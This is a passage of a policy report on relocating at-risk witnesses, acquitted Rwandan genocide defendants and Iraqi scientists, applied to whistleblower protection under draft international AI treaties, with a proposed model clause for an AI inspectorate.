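Most of these answers are defensible individually, but together they meant that for three years the witnesses could not get an effective review of their detention from any court outside Congo. Congo was responsible for the original imprisonment and was also the state they feared.

At least two of them apparently escaped the worst of what they feared. Ndjabu and Iribi were free by 2020, when Congo's government sent them with other former militia figures to negotiate with an armed group in the northeast. But Kabila had left office the year before, so their freedom does not show that the men were wrong to be afraid in 2011.

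The ICC had promised Congo that it would return the imprisoned witnesses, but no other state had promised to admit them. The judges could postpone the return but do little else. An organization that takes temporary custody of a state's prisoner should therefore settle in advance what happens if the prisoner asks not to go back.

### Seventeen years in Arusha

States refused to admit people in Arusha, including men whom a UN court had acquitted. The court cleared André Ntagerura, a former Rwandan transport minister, of all charges in February 2004. He was afraid to return to Rwanda, whose government had opposed the acquittal, so he moved into a UN safe house.

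An acquitted person's fate depended heavily on whether a state was willing to help. The tribunal acquitted Ntagerura and Emmanuel Bagambiki, a former local governor, in the same trial. Belgium admitted Bagambiki in 2007. Ntagerura asked to go to Canada, which did not accept him. In 2008 he asked the tribunal to seek Canada's cooperation.

The tribunal's statute required all UN members to cooperate with it, and this duty was binding because the Security Council had imposed it. But Article 28 described the duty as cooperation in investigating and prosecuting people accused of crimes. In November 2008 the appeals judges decided that it did not oblige states to help relocate people who had been acquitted, so the tribunal could only ask Canada and other governments to help.

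The Security Council could probably have used its binding powers to require states to admit people whom the courts had held, just as it had required states to arrest suspects. Instead, it called on states to cooperate. Governments had accepted a duty to hand over fugitives, but they evidently did not want a duty to take these people in.

The appeals judges also told the Registrar to ask UNHCR for help with Ntagerura. Turner (2026), in *The United Nations legacy of international criminal justice*, takes this as at least tacit recognition that he was a refugee. That is probably too strong, because asking UNHCR for help does not decide whether someone meets the refugee definition. An acquittal does not decide this either, since the exclusion that applied to the witnesses in The Hague requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

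So the safe house became a long-term home. Some residents had served their sentences and others had been acquitted, but both groups faced much the same problem. They could move freely around Arusha, according to Daily Maverick's *Genocide prisoners resist repatriation to Rwanda fearing for their lives* (2026). Tanzania allowed this under its headquarters agreement with the UN, which required it to facilitate their temporary stay, but it had not agreed to let them settle there.

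### The agreement with Niger

By 2021 the Rwanda tribunal had closed, and a smaller UN court, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, had taken over its remaining work. On 15 November 2021 the UN signed an agreement with Niger to relocate nine of the men. One did not consent to go and died six months later. The International Bar Association's *Let lawyers do their work* reports that the other eight moved from Arusha to a house in Niamey, Niger's capital, in early December, with identity cards from the government and enough money for a year.

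For about three weeks, the men had nearly everything they had lacked in Arusha, including papers from a state and permission to live there. They were supposed to be able to support themselves after the first year. On 13 December, the president of the Mechanism told the Security Council that the agreement was a milestone.

Rwanda's representative criticized it at the same meeting. He said there was evidence that some of the men had engaged in subversive activities even after their acquittals, and he hoped Niger would not let them do so on its territory. On 25 December the Nigerien authorities took the men's papers. Within days the government ordered them to leave the country, and police surrounded the house.

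Niger's official explanation was "diplomatic reasons", according to *UN orders Niger to suspend expulsion of eight Rwandans*. Journalists for Justice cited press reports of pressure from Rwanda and France, which the Nigerien government never had to confirm or deny. Its lawyers told the Mechanism in January 2022 that it was entitled to withhold the diplomatic reasons. They also said the presence of the eight men, who were elderly or middle-aged, threatened public order, but did not explain how the men had become a threat in three weeks.

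On 31 December a Mechanism judge, Joseph Masanche, ordered Niger to suspend the expulsion. The order may have helped, since Niger let the men stay for another month and then did not expel them. But the government did not accept the judge's authority. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, it argued that the agreement left disputes to negotiation or another method both sides accepted, and that the Mechanism had no power to decide this one.

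The men had relied on a treaty between the UN and Niger when they moved, but they were not parties to it. If Niger broke the treaty, the UN could protest and negotiate, but the men could not take Niger to a court whose rulings it had agreed to obey. They did go to local courts, and legal fees used up the money meant to last them the year.

### What the judges could order

On 7 February 2022 Masanche found that Niger had breached the agreement. He ordered the Registrar to bring the men back to Arusha temporarily, until another state could take them. Tanzania refused to admit them, arguing that its duty to facilitate their stay had ended when they left for Niger.

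The order failed because, although the Mechanism had a branch in Arusha with offices and staff, Tanzania controlled access to it. In March the judge told the Registrar to keep negotiating with Niger and other states instead. In May the appeals judges confirmed that states had no duty to cooperate in relocating people who had been acquitted or had served their sentences.

Meanwhile, the men's life in Niamey had come to resemble imprisonment. They left the house only for medical emergencies, and the ICRC began visiting them as it visits prisoners. Innocent Sagahutu, a former army captain who had served a 15-year sentence, said he would rather be back in the UN's detention facility in Arusha.

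The Mechanism could at least order its own staff to spend money. In January 2023, the judge held that it still owed the men a duty of care, because Niger had not given them the chance to support themselves promised in the agreement. He ordered the Registry to pay each man another $10,000, and did the same a year later. The payments helped only with the cost of confinement, and the judge warned that they were not an annual entitlement.

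In July 2024 he invited the men to explain why they could not go to Rwanda and, if they could, why the UN should keep supporting them in Niger. Later that year, a possible offer from a third state where the men were willing to go failed to materialize. Rwandan officials and others had described it in the media as an attempt to destabilize Rwanda.

In the IRMCT's *Decision in Relation to the Order to Show Cause* (2025), Masanche reasoned that Rwanda was obliged to admit its own nationals and had repeatedly promised to receive these men as free citizens. Rwanda had given written assurances that they could live there without fear of harm or of prosecution for crimes they had already been tried for. The IRMCT's statute also protected them from a second trial for the same acts.

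The men replied that the assurances were narrow and did not rule out other charges. They also cited reports of disappearances, torture and killings of government opponents in Rwanda. Prosper Mugiraneza, a former minister whom the tribunal had acquitted, described a hostile campaign against him by Rwandan officials and media. The judge nevertheless considered the objective threat "very general and speculative", and thought that international attention would help to protect the men.

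His reasoning has some force, since UN judges had already sent several genocide cases to Rwanda for trial and could watch what happened to the defendants. But attention fades, probably faster when the court that supervises the assurances is closing. The evidence about Mugiraneza was also more specific than the judge's summary suggests. A promise from the state a person fears is weak protection unless someone can enforce it, and the Mechanism had just been unable to enforce a signed treaty against Niger.

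Judge Masanche gave each man up to $11,500 for 2025 and $12,400 for 2026, and ended the Mechanism's duty to support them in Niger on 31 December 2026. He did not order anyone to go to Rwanda. After that date, those who did not want to return there could apply for asylum or another legal status in Niger, which had tried to expel them. Ntagerura had argued that ending the money would in effect force them to go to Rwanda, and the judge answered that they now had a year's notice.

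### Their position in 2026

By June 2026, four of the eight had died in Niger. The four survivors were still living under police guard, without their papers. A representative of their families told Daily Maverick that the survivors needed permission even to go out and buy medicine.

Rwanda repeated its offer to the Security Council that month, when its justice minister said the country was ready to receive its nationals who had been acquitted or had finished their sentences. These men therefore have a country that will admit them, as Edward Snowden did in 2013, but this is of little use to them if they are right about what would happen to them there.

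The Mechanism's future was also in dispute. In June the Security Council failed to agree on a resolution about its mandate. Russia claims that the Mechanism ceased to exist on 1 July. Nine states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, replied on 28 July that it continues unless the Council decides otherwise, according to Newsbeast's *Σύγκρουση στον ΟΗΕ*. The UN Secretary-General agrees with them and has reappointed the Mechanism's judges. Their reading seems better, because the Council's 2010 resolution creating the Mechanism provides for further two-year periods after each review. Even so, people who depend on a temporary body for their safety have to worry that it may close while they are still in danger.

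Turner, a Montreal lawyer, blames the Mechanism for much of the failure. She calculates that the Registrar contacted only 45 or 46 governments, less than a quarter of UN members, and finds no evidence that he approached UNHCR even after the men had applied to it for asylum in Niger. She notes that the UN had agreements with 22 countries to take convicted prisoners but signed only one agreement to resettle these men.

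Her criticism of the search is persuasive, since a few more letters would have taken very little effort. The comparison with prisoners is less straightforward, because a state that takes a prisoner knows where that person will be, and the UN pays some states to hold them. Senegal and Benin together receive about $500,000 a year for 21 convicts, or roughly $24,000 per convict. A free man needs a residence permit and perhaps a job, and may stay for the rest of his life. Still, it was perverse that the UN found it easier to place people it had convicted than people it had acquitted.

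### How witness relocation agreements work

The ICC has tried to avoid this situation for threatened witnesses by asking states for help in advance. Its rules allow the Registrar to negotiate relocation agreements, in which a state sets out how it will receive witnesses and others put at risk by their testimony. The state provides permission to enter and live there, local papers and, if necessary, a new identity, none of which the court can provide itself.

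The ICC's witness protection staff usually begin by assessing the threat. They prefer less drastic measures, such as better security at home or a move within the same country, because relocation abroad cuts people off from their work and relatives. If only a move abroad would keep the person safe, the court approaches a suitable state in confidence. That state examines the person and their family, decides whether to accept them, and arranges their entry and legal status. The court and the state agree on who pays. A special fund lets willing but poor states take part at little cost.

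The exact number of agreements is hard to establish, partly because the rules allow them to be confidential. There were probably around two dozen by the early 2020s, when the court had more than 120 member states. The court has continued to ask for more. In a report to the ICC Assembly of States Parties, where the member states meet, it listed relocation among the subjects on which the prosecutor's office supports new agreements.

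Signing an agreement does not normally oblige a state to accept every witness the court proposes. The state decides on each person separately, much as governments have done with visas for refugees since 1922.

A state may have good reasons to refuse a witness. The witness may have belonged to a militia, need expensive medical care, or have ten dependants. The state may already have a large community from the witness's country, which would help the witness settle but also make them easier for an enemy to find. It may also not want to offend the government the witness has accused. A court that learns of these objections early can try another country, so having a dozen willing states is much more useful than having one.

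The Rome Statute requires member states to cooperate with the ICC, including by helping to protect witnesses. But as the court's judges recognized in 2011, the ICC cannot use this duty to force a state to admit a particular person. Relocating the Congolese prisoners would also have been difficult. The court would have had to find a state willing to admit suspected militia members, and then explain to Congo why it was not returning prisoners whom Congo had transferred only temporarily.

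Confidential relocation agreements give a hostile government less opportunity to apply pressure than the Niger agreement did, because the government may not know which state to approach. The UN announced the Niger agreement at a public meeting of the Security Council, in front of the government the men feared, and Niger changed its mind less than two weeks later. But secrecy also makes it harder for a witness to seek public support if the host changes its mind. The agreement therefore needs to give the witness a secure residence status under the host's law, which local courts can enforce without waiting for the organization to negotiate.

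## What could an AI inspectorate do itself, and what would it need from states?

Several draft treaties would limit the development of AI, and the more detailed ones would create an international body to check that states comply. They also include protections for people who report violations. No such inspectorate existed in October 2026, so the only way to judge these protections is to compare them with those other organizations have been able to provide.

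The detailed drafts make states responsible for asylum and travel documents, which is sensible because only a state can admit a person to its territory. The drafts are much vaguer about which state has to act and how the reporter would reach that state.

### What the draft treaties promise

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that using present methods to build AI much smarter than humans would lead to human extinction. A draft treaty on the book's website would ban such AI and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. Article X would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith and with credible information, including employees, suppliers and public officials. It would also cover relatives and close associates whom the report puts at risk.

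The agency would run secure reporting channels and keep reporters' identities confidential. Member states, not the agency, would offer reporters and their families "asylum or humanitarian protection", give them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journey.

The same article forbids retaliation, including imprisonment, visa cancellation and "restriction of movement". It does not mention passport cancellation. A ban on restricting movement would arguably cover that, but the treaty should list it explicitly, because cancelling a passport is a quick and easy way to strand someone abroad.

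A bigger weakness is that the duty to offer asylum falls on the members in general. Read literally, it applies to every member, even the one the reporter has accused, but no particular member has to act first, so each could reasonably suggest that another was better placed to help. Article X also does not require members to recognize each other's safe-conduct documents or to readmit the holder after a trip.

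The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research organization where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a fuller text in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It repeats the promises to reporters almost word for word but puts them into a different structure, which makes them less reliable for someone who accuses the United States or China.

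In the book's draft, a council of 15 states runs the agency and can order a short-notice inspection by majority vote, according to *Article III*. In the MIRI agreement, the council initially consists of only the United States and China and decides unanimously, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Either government could therefore block an inspection prompted by a report about its own conduct.

The MIRI agreement also requires its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments. The same article allows the body to disclose a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary, and the agreement does not specify which rule prevails. An engineer at an American or Chinese company would have good reason to assume that her government would read her report, and a detailed report can identify its source even without a name.

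Inspectors could also interview researchers under the agreement, but the researcher's home state could oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". This might protect the researcher from bullying by a foreign interviewer, but it would also put an official from her own government in the room while she decided whether to accuse it.

Scher and colleagues say they added protection for whistleblowers because the nuclear inspection system does not protect informants from their own governments. They also think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement before AI whistleblowing clearly qualified someone for asylum. This caution is justified because the Convention protects people who fear persecution for certain reasons, such as their political opinions, and a government can say it is only prosecuting an employee for revealing secrets. Some whistleblowers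 would still qualify, but they should not have to leave their employer, their country and possibly their family before finding out whether they do.

Other proposals are less detailed. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), states promise whistleblowers only "appropriate protections". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends asylum guarantees and interviews in neutral places, and rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. That rating seems right for a hotline but optimistic for asylum guarantees, because governments would have to agree to take people whom a powerful state might want back.

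*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that people may be more willing to report violations if they and their families are guaranteed asylum. It adds that inspectors might badly need these reports because a secret project could be hard to find from outside. AI research requires relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

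None of these proposals is close to becoming law. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published their agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

### The plan to interview Iraqi scientists abroad

Inspectors came closest to having such powers in Iraq. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, adopted on 8 November 2002, gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The IAEA was to inspect for nuclear weapons, and a UN commission called UNMOVIC was to inspect for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Paragraph 5 allowed both to interview anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without Iraqi officials present. They could also "facilitate the travel" of interviewees and their families out of the country.

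The resolution required Iraq to cooperate but only requested that UN members give the inspectors their full support, so it did not oblige any other state to admit the people who left. UNMOVIC staff got the immunities of experts on mission, and visas on arrival if they showed a UN laissez-passer or certificate, but the Iraqi scientists who informed them got no immunity, travel document or promise of a place to live.

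Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, said at a press conference on 15 November 2002 that he understood why interviews abroad might be necessary, but doubted that it was practical to take people out of Iraq if the government would not allow it. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British inquiry into the war, quotes him in *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. British officials also recorded his worry about extracting Iraqis, perhaps with many relatives, and "then holding them perhaps indefinitely". According to the Inquiry, the US government admitted that it had not thought all this through.

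The United States still pressed UNMOVIC to encourage scientists to defect, and some American officials wanted to remove experts by force if they would not leave voluntarily (Nadis, *Spiriting away scientists*). Blix replied that his team would not abduct anyone and was "not serving as a defection agency". On 19 December he told the Security Council that the resolution authorized taking people out, but only with their consent and after careful examination of the practical arrangements (Blix, *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, 2002). Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, sounded more willing, saying his agency would "not hesitate" to use the power if it needed to (Dawn, *Inspectors may quiz scientists from Iraq*, 2002).

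A few governments offered part of what the scientists needed. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that Cyprus had agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum, and that Britain and the United States had offered to take scientists and their families. British sources told the Mail & Guardian that any scientist who provided information would almost certainly get asylum in Britain, but suggested a problem with neighbouring countries such as Turkey and Jordan. A bill in the US Senate would have provided visas for Iraqi weapons scientists. The scientists still had to get out of Iraq to use any of these offers.

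The inspectors could not even get most people to talk alone in Baghdad. One man came to a hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness (UN News, *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*). By early 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 28 people for interviews without observers, and none had agreed, according to an account carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. In January, Iraq effectively ruled out interviews abroad (*IRAQI SCIENTISTS STAYING PUT* (2003)).

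The IAEA did slightly better. It interviewed 17 people at places it chose. At first they refused to be interviewed without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to be alone with the inspectors but asked them to tape the conversation, presumably so that they could prove to their own government what they had said. Only two eventually spoke in private without a tape. The Iraq Inquiry also records that the IAEA settled the arrangements for interviews outside Iraq before the inspections stopped in March 2003, when war was imminent. No Iraqi appears to have left the country for an interview.

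By mid-February Iraq had accepted the inspectors' right to private interviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. With more time, some scientists might have gone to Cyprus. But the plan relied on people volunteering under a government that had killed defectors. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who defected in 1995 and led inspectors to a large hoard of weapons documents on a chicken farm, was lured back to Iraq and killed.

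The scientists' silence also did not prove that they had something to hide, although American officials had warned that Iraq would breach the resolution by obstructing interviews. American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, so many of those who refused may have had little to reveal. They were probably afraid of what their government would think they had said. An AI inspectorate should likewise report a refused interview without inferring a violation from it.

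### Five ways to provide papers and a home

A treaty could provide reporters with identity or travel documents in several ways, some of which would also give them a right of residence. The table assumes that the treaty requires its members to recognize any document it creates.

| Arrangement | Identity | Travel | Return | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member states issue documents in their own names | Yes | Yes, between members | Yes, if the issuing state promises it | Only if a state grants it separately |
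| Member states issue documents in the agency's name | Yes | Yes, between members | Yes, if the issuing state promises it | Only if a state grants it separately |
| The agency issues its own document | Yes | Yes, between members | Only if a particular state promises it | Only if a state grants it separately |
| The agency hires the reporter | Yes | On official trips, normally with a national passport as well | To the host state, while the job lasts | In the host state, while the job lasts |
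| Several states pledge places in advance | Yes, after arrival | Only with a document for the journey | Normally, once the person is resident | Yes |

Documents that states issue in their own names are the easiest to set up. Governments already have passport offices, border officers recognize the documents, and the issuing state can promise to take the holder back. The safe-conduct documents in the AI drafts seem to be of this kind. The difficulty is political, because a government would visibly be giving papers to another state's national, and the accused state would know which government to blame.

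Issuing documents in the agency's name is meant to reduce this problem, but it adds little because the accused state would soon find out which government had really issued them. Governments rejected a version of this arrangement for refugees in 1945.

An agency that issued its own travel document would not have to find a government willing to issue one. That would help if a reporter had to leave a country within hours or feared that a government clerk might leak the application. The agreements on travel documents for Namibians show that states can promise to recognize a booklet issued by an organization and to let its holder return. But the document would work only on routes through member states, and an airline clerk who had never seen one might refuse to let the holder board.

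Hiring the reporter gives them several benefits, including an income. This suits an engineer whom the inspectorate wants to employ, but it is a poor general solution because the protection ends with the job.

Only places pledged by states provide a permanent home. Scher and colleagues cite two US laws that made such pledges. A 1949 act let the government admit up to a hundred defectors and family members a year if this served national security or intelligence. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons experts. Both laws were for people the United States wanted for its own reasons. An inspectorate would need places for people who were useful to the treaty, even if the admitting state gained nothing from them.

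States would not need to pledge many places. If five states each pledged ten a year, and a typical reporter brought four relatives, there would be room for ten households. That would probably be enough for an inspectorate in most years, though not if a whole research team left together.

The best arrangement is therefore for several states to pledge places for protected persons, who could travel there on the agency's own document. If the admitting state is willing to issue papers itself, the agency need not use its own. Pledges from several states are much better than a pledge from one, because a single government may change its mind, as Niger's did soon after the UN sent a group of men there in 2021.

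### A model clause

The following clause is this report's own draft and does not come from any published treaty or proposal. In it, "the Agency" means the inspectorate and "Parties" means the states that have joined the treaty.

> **Protection of reporters**
>
> 1. A reporter is anyone who in good faith gives the Agency information about a suspected violation of this Treaty. Protection applies even if the information proves wrong, and extends to relatives and associates whom the report puts in danger.
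>
> 2. A Party shall not punish a reporter for making a report or for copying the evidence needed for it. A Party shall not, because of a report, cancel or refuse a passport, prevent anyone from leaving the country, or ask another state to return anyone.
>
> 3. On joining, each Party shall pledge places for reporters and their families or contribute to a fund that supports them. This Treaty shall enter into force only when at least five Parties have pledged places.
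>
> 4. When a Party has agreed to admit a reporter, the Agency may issue the reporter a protection document. All Parties shall recognize this document as valid for travel and let the holder cross their territory to reach the admitting Party.
>
> 5. The admitting Party shall certify that the holder may enter and return. This certification shall remain valid until the holder has a permanent right to live in that country or another.
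>
> 6. The admitting Party shall give the reporter and accompanying relatives a right to live and work there that its own courts can enforce. It shall honour this right even if it withdraws from this Treaty.
>
> 7. A Party may screen people before admitting them and may refuse anyone who has committed a serious crime or endangers its security. It shall give the Agency its reasons for any refusal, and the Agency may approach another Party.
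>
> 8. The Agency shall reveal a reporter's identity only to states that need it to arrange the journey or admission. This paragraph prevails over any duty to share information. An accused Party shall take no part in decisions about the reporter's protection.
>
> 9. The Agency may house a reporter who consents, and the reporter may leave at any time. A host state shall not treat this as sheltering a fugitive if the only alleged offence is conduct that paragraph 2 protects.

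Paragraph 4 follows the Red Cross practice of finding a destination before issuing the document, which makes it easier to get the document recognized. Paragraph 6 matters because MIRI's agreement lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice, and a reporter should not lose her home when that happens.

Paragraph 1 covers only reports to the Agency. The two AI drafts also protect people who give information directly to another member state. Under those drafts, an American engineer could apparently hand evidence of a violation to Chinese intelligence and claim protection as a whistleblower if she acted in good faith. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that, and China would surely object to a Chinese engineer doing the same with American intelligence. Limiting protection to reports to the Agency gives up some information but makes the clause easier to defend.

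Paragraph 2 is the weakest part. A government can still punish a reporter by accusing her of something else, such as tax fraud or stealing unrelated files. The clause does not bind states outside the treaty, and a member willing to run a secret AI project may be willing to break this promise too. The reporter's safety would depend mainly on states that had nothing to do with the violation.

### A reporter abroad whose passport is cancelled

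Suppose an engineer attending a conference abroad tells the inspectorate about an undeclared data centre in her home country. Her government finds out and cancels her passport. It can also report the passport to Interpol's database of lost, stolen and revoked documents, so a border officer who scans the passport may get a warning.

Her position is comparatively good because she is already outside the accused state. The inspectorate can record her identity and her account before her employer deletes her from its systems. It can pay for a lawyer and contact the states that have pledged places. Meanwhile, the country she is in has to let her stay, through an asylum application or a temporary permit. Under the model clause, a state that agreed to take her would certify her right to enter and return, and the agency would then give her a travel document for the flight.

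Without such a clause, the agency would have to ask one government after another. The country where she is staying might recognize her as a refugee and give her a Convention travel document, but that could take months or years. Appointing her to the staff would not help immediately, because the UN currently requires a copy of a valid national passport to issue a laissez-passer.

Safe housing works well if a protected person consents to it and the local government tolerates it. She could live in an ordinary flat at a confidential address rather than in the agency's offices. The address would not protect her from an extradition request, so the agency should tell the local authorities enough to get a promise that they will not arrest her. The flat might protect her from being kidnapped or tricked into leaving. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, was in London in 1986 to give a newspaper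 details of Israel's weapons programme when an Israeli agent persuaded him to go to Rome. Other agents seized him there and took him to Israel, where he served 18 years in prison. Residents are free to leave a safe house, so staff also need to explain why an unexpected invitation may be dangerous.

A protected person's family may still be in the accused state. The clause obliges that state to let them leave, but if it refuses, the agency can do little more than publicize the refusal and complain to the other members. The agency should therefore ask about relatives before doing anything that could reveal who made the report.

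### A reporter still inside the accused state

A reporter who is still in the accused state is much harder to help. Her government controls the exits, and no document from the agency will get her past an officer with orders to stop her. Dumitru Mazilu, for example, could not leave Romania even though he had a UN appointment.

The agency can best protect an employee who reports to it by preventing her government from learning that she has reported anything. This starts with how she makes contact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a state might block or alter employees' messages, and suggests that they instead visit a building the inspectors physically secure. If all employees had to make such visits, nobody could tell which of them had talked. The paper concedes that this would be especially impractical at larger companies in the AI supply chain, some of which have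 about 100,000 employees.

Inspectors could also interview people in groups. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned*, the United States proposed in 2002 that Iraqi specialists be summoned to repeated interviews, sometimes as many as 50 at a time, so that Iraq's government would not know which of them interested the UN. The idea is sensible for AI laboratories, where a few hundred people may know enough to be worth interviewing. But if inspectors arrive at a hidden site the day after the interviews, the government will have a fairly short list of suspects.

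The inspectorate may have to choose between the reporter's safety and the evidence. The Los Angeles Times quoted Kenneth Pollack, a former Iraq specialist on the US National Security Council, as saying that inspectors had to act on a defector's information within 24 to 48 hours, before Iraq could clean up the site. An AI project could probably delete files or move its work to rented computers even faster. A reporter with a valid passport should ideally leave on an ordinary trip before the inspectors act. If the inspectors cannot wait, they should tell her and let her decide whether to give them the information that would identify her.

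The treaty should let the agency invite people to be interviewed abroad, as resolution 1441 did. To stop someone from going, the government would then have to obstruct an official invitation, which is more conspicuous than refusing an exit permit. But the invitation would also draw attention to the person invited. The agency should therefore invite many people, including some who know nothing important, and the admitting states should be ready to take any who decide not to go home.

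The agency should house a reporter in the accused state only in an emergency, as a last resort, and should start negotiating her departure on the first day. It can put her in its local office if a mob or an unofficial gang is after her, and perhaps if police come without a lawful order. If the office agreement bars the office from sheltering people who are avoiding arrest, as headquarters agreements usually do, the agency would need an exception such as paragraph 9. Even with one, she could be stuck inside for years, because the accused state would still control the road to the airport. A flat in the city would be worse, since the police could enter it.

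### A reporter in a host state that is itself accused

Suppose instead that the inspectorate has its headquarters in a country with large AI companies, and someone accuses one of those companies of running an illegal project with the government's help. The accuser might be a citizen of that country or a foreigner who works there. The state she fears also issues the inspectors' visas and controls the streets around their office.

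Appointing her to the staff would probably help least in this case, because the host government would learn that she worked for the agency and the job would not protect her for a report she had already made. If she were a foreigner, she could also lose her right to stay by leaving her company for a job that the host refused to recognize.

The agency's travel document is more useful, but it has the same weakness at the airport as in any accused state. If a protected person has a valid passport and no one suspects her yet, she should fly out on it. The agency can have a place and a return promise ready for her elsewhere. It should arrange these from a second office in another country, so that the host state cannot read every application or delay every meeting.

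Housing a protected person in the host country is risky even if the agreement normally works well. An ordinary flat has no immunity, and the agency may have a duty not to shelter her at its headquarters. Paragraph 9 would help in principle, but the host would be applying it in a dispute about its own conduct. The agency should therefore agree on housing with another state before any accusation arises. It could then move her there with her consent and continue the interviews at the second office.

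The agency would also have to keep the case secret from the host's representatives. The MIRI agreement makes this impossible if the accused host is the United States or China, because its technical body must share all its information with both countries. An inspectorate could still work under such a rule by relying on satellite images and power records. But it should not promise confidentiality to people who report to it if its treaty requires it to share their reports.

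### What governments would object to

Governments would have good reason to want to know whom they were admitting, since a reporter might have a criminal record or work for a foreign intelligence service. Paragraph 7 lets each state screen people and refuse them. Someone in danger may need to move before screening is finished, so states could grant a short-term entry permit and complete the checks after arrival, while the agency keeps looking for other places in case the state refuses. Governments can reasonably check fingerprints or ask their own intelligence services, but they should not ask the accused state about the person.

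A more serious concern is espionage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying whistleblowers may look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". An AI researcher who reports a treaty violation may also know new training methods that a competitor would want, and the state that gives her residence could ask for them. The accused government might then complain, with some justification, that the protection scheme was a way to recruit its scientists.

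Blix evidently understood this when he refused to run a defection agency. American officials also saw an advantage in the UN's independence. One told the Los Angeles Times that Iraqi scientists would not go to the CIA because it would finish them as Iraqis, but that those who went to the UN could say they had not betrayed their country. An AI inspectorate should protect that distinction. It could place reporters mainly in countries without leading AI companies, have only its own staff question them, and bar them from restricted research for several years. Some information would still leak, because no treaty can stop intelligence officers from approaching reporters informally.

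Governments may also worry about what the inspectorate learns. In April 2003 American officials were reluctant to let UNMOVIC inspectors handle intelligence about weapons networks outside Iraq, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Iraq had the opposite complaint, with good reason, because American intelligence had used the UN's previous inspection commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as newspapers reported in 1999. A separate protection unit would help with both problems. Inspectors need to know what a protected person saw, but most do not need to know where she lives, and the staff who find her a flat do not need details of a secret AI model.

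Finally, a promise of residence in a safe and prosperous country would tempt some people to lie. In the best-known example, an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence services called Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story in its case for war, and he admitted in 2011 that he had invented it.

Granting asylum only for information that turns out to be true would be a bad rule. The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses a rule like this for money, paying whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines their tips lead to. But an honest reporter seeking asylum may have misunderstood what she saw, or inspectors may arrive after someone has removed the evidence, and her government may still want to punish her.

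The agency could instead make any payment conditional on verification, and base protection on whether the person reported in good faith and is in danger. It can check that the person worked where they say they did and could have seen what they describe. It should look for independent evidence before accusing a state, since the worst consequence of Curveball's lies came from governments that relied on them. A person who knowingly lied should lose the special place, although the admitting state still must not send them to a country where they face persecution or torture. This would let a few dishonest people stay, which some governments will dislike, but it would be worse to turn away someone who told the truth because the evidence has disappeared.
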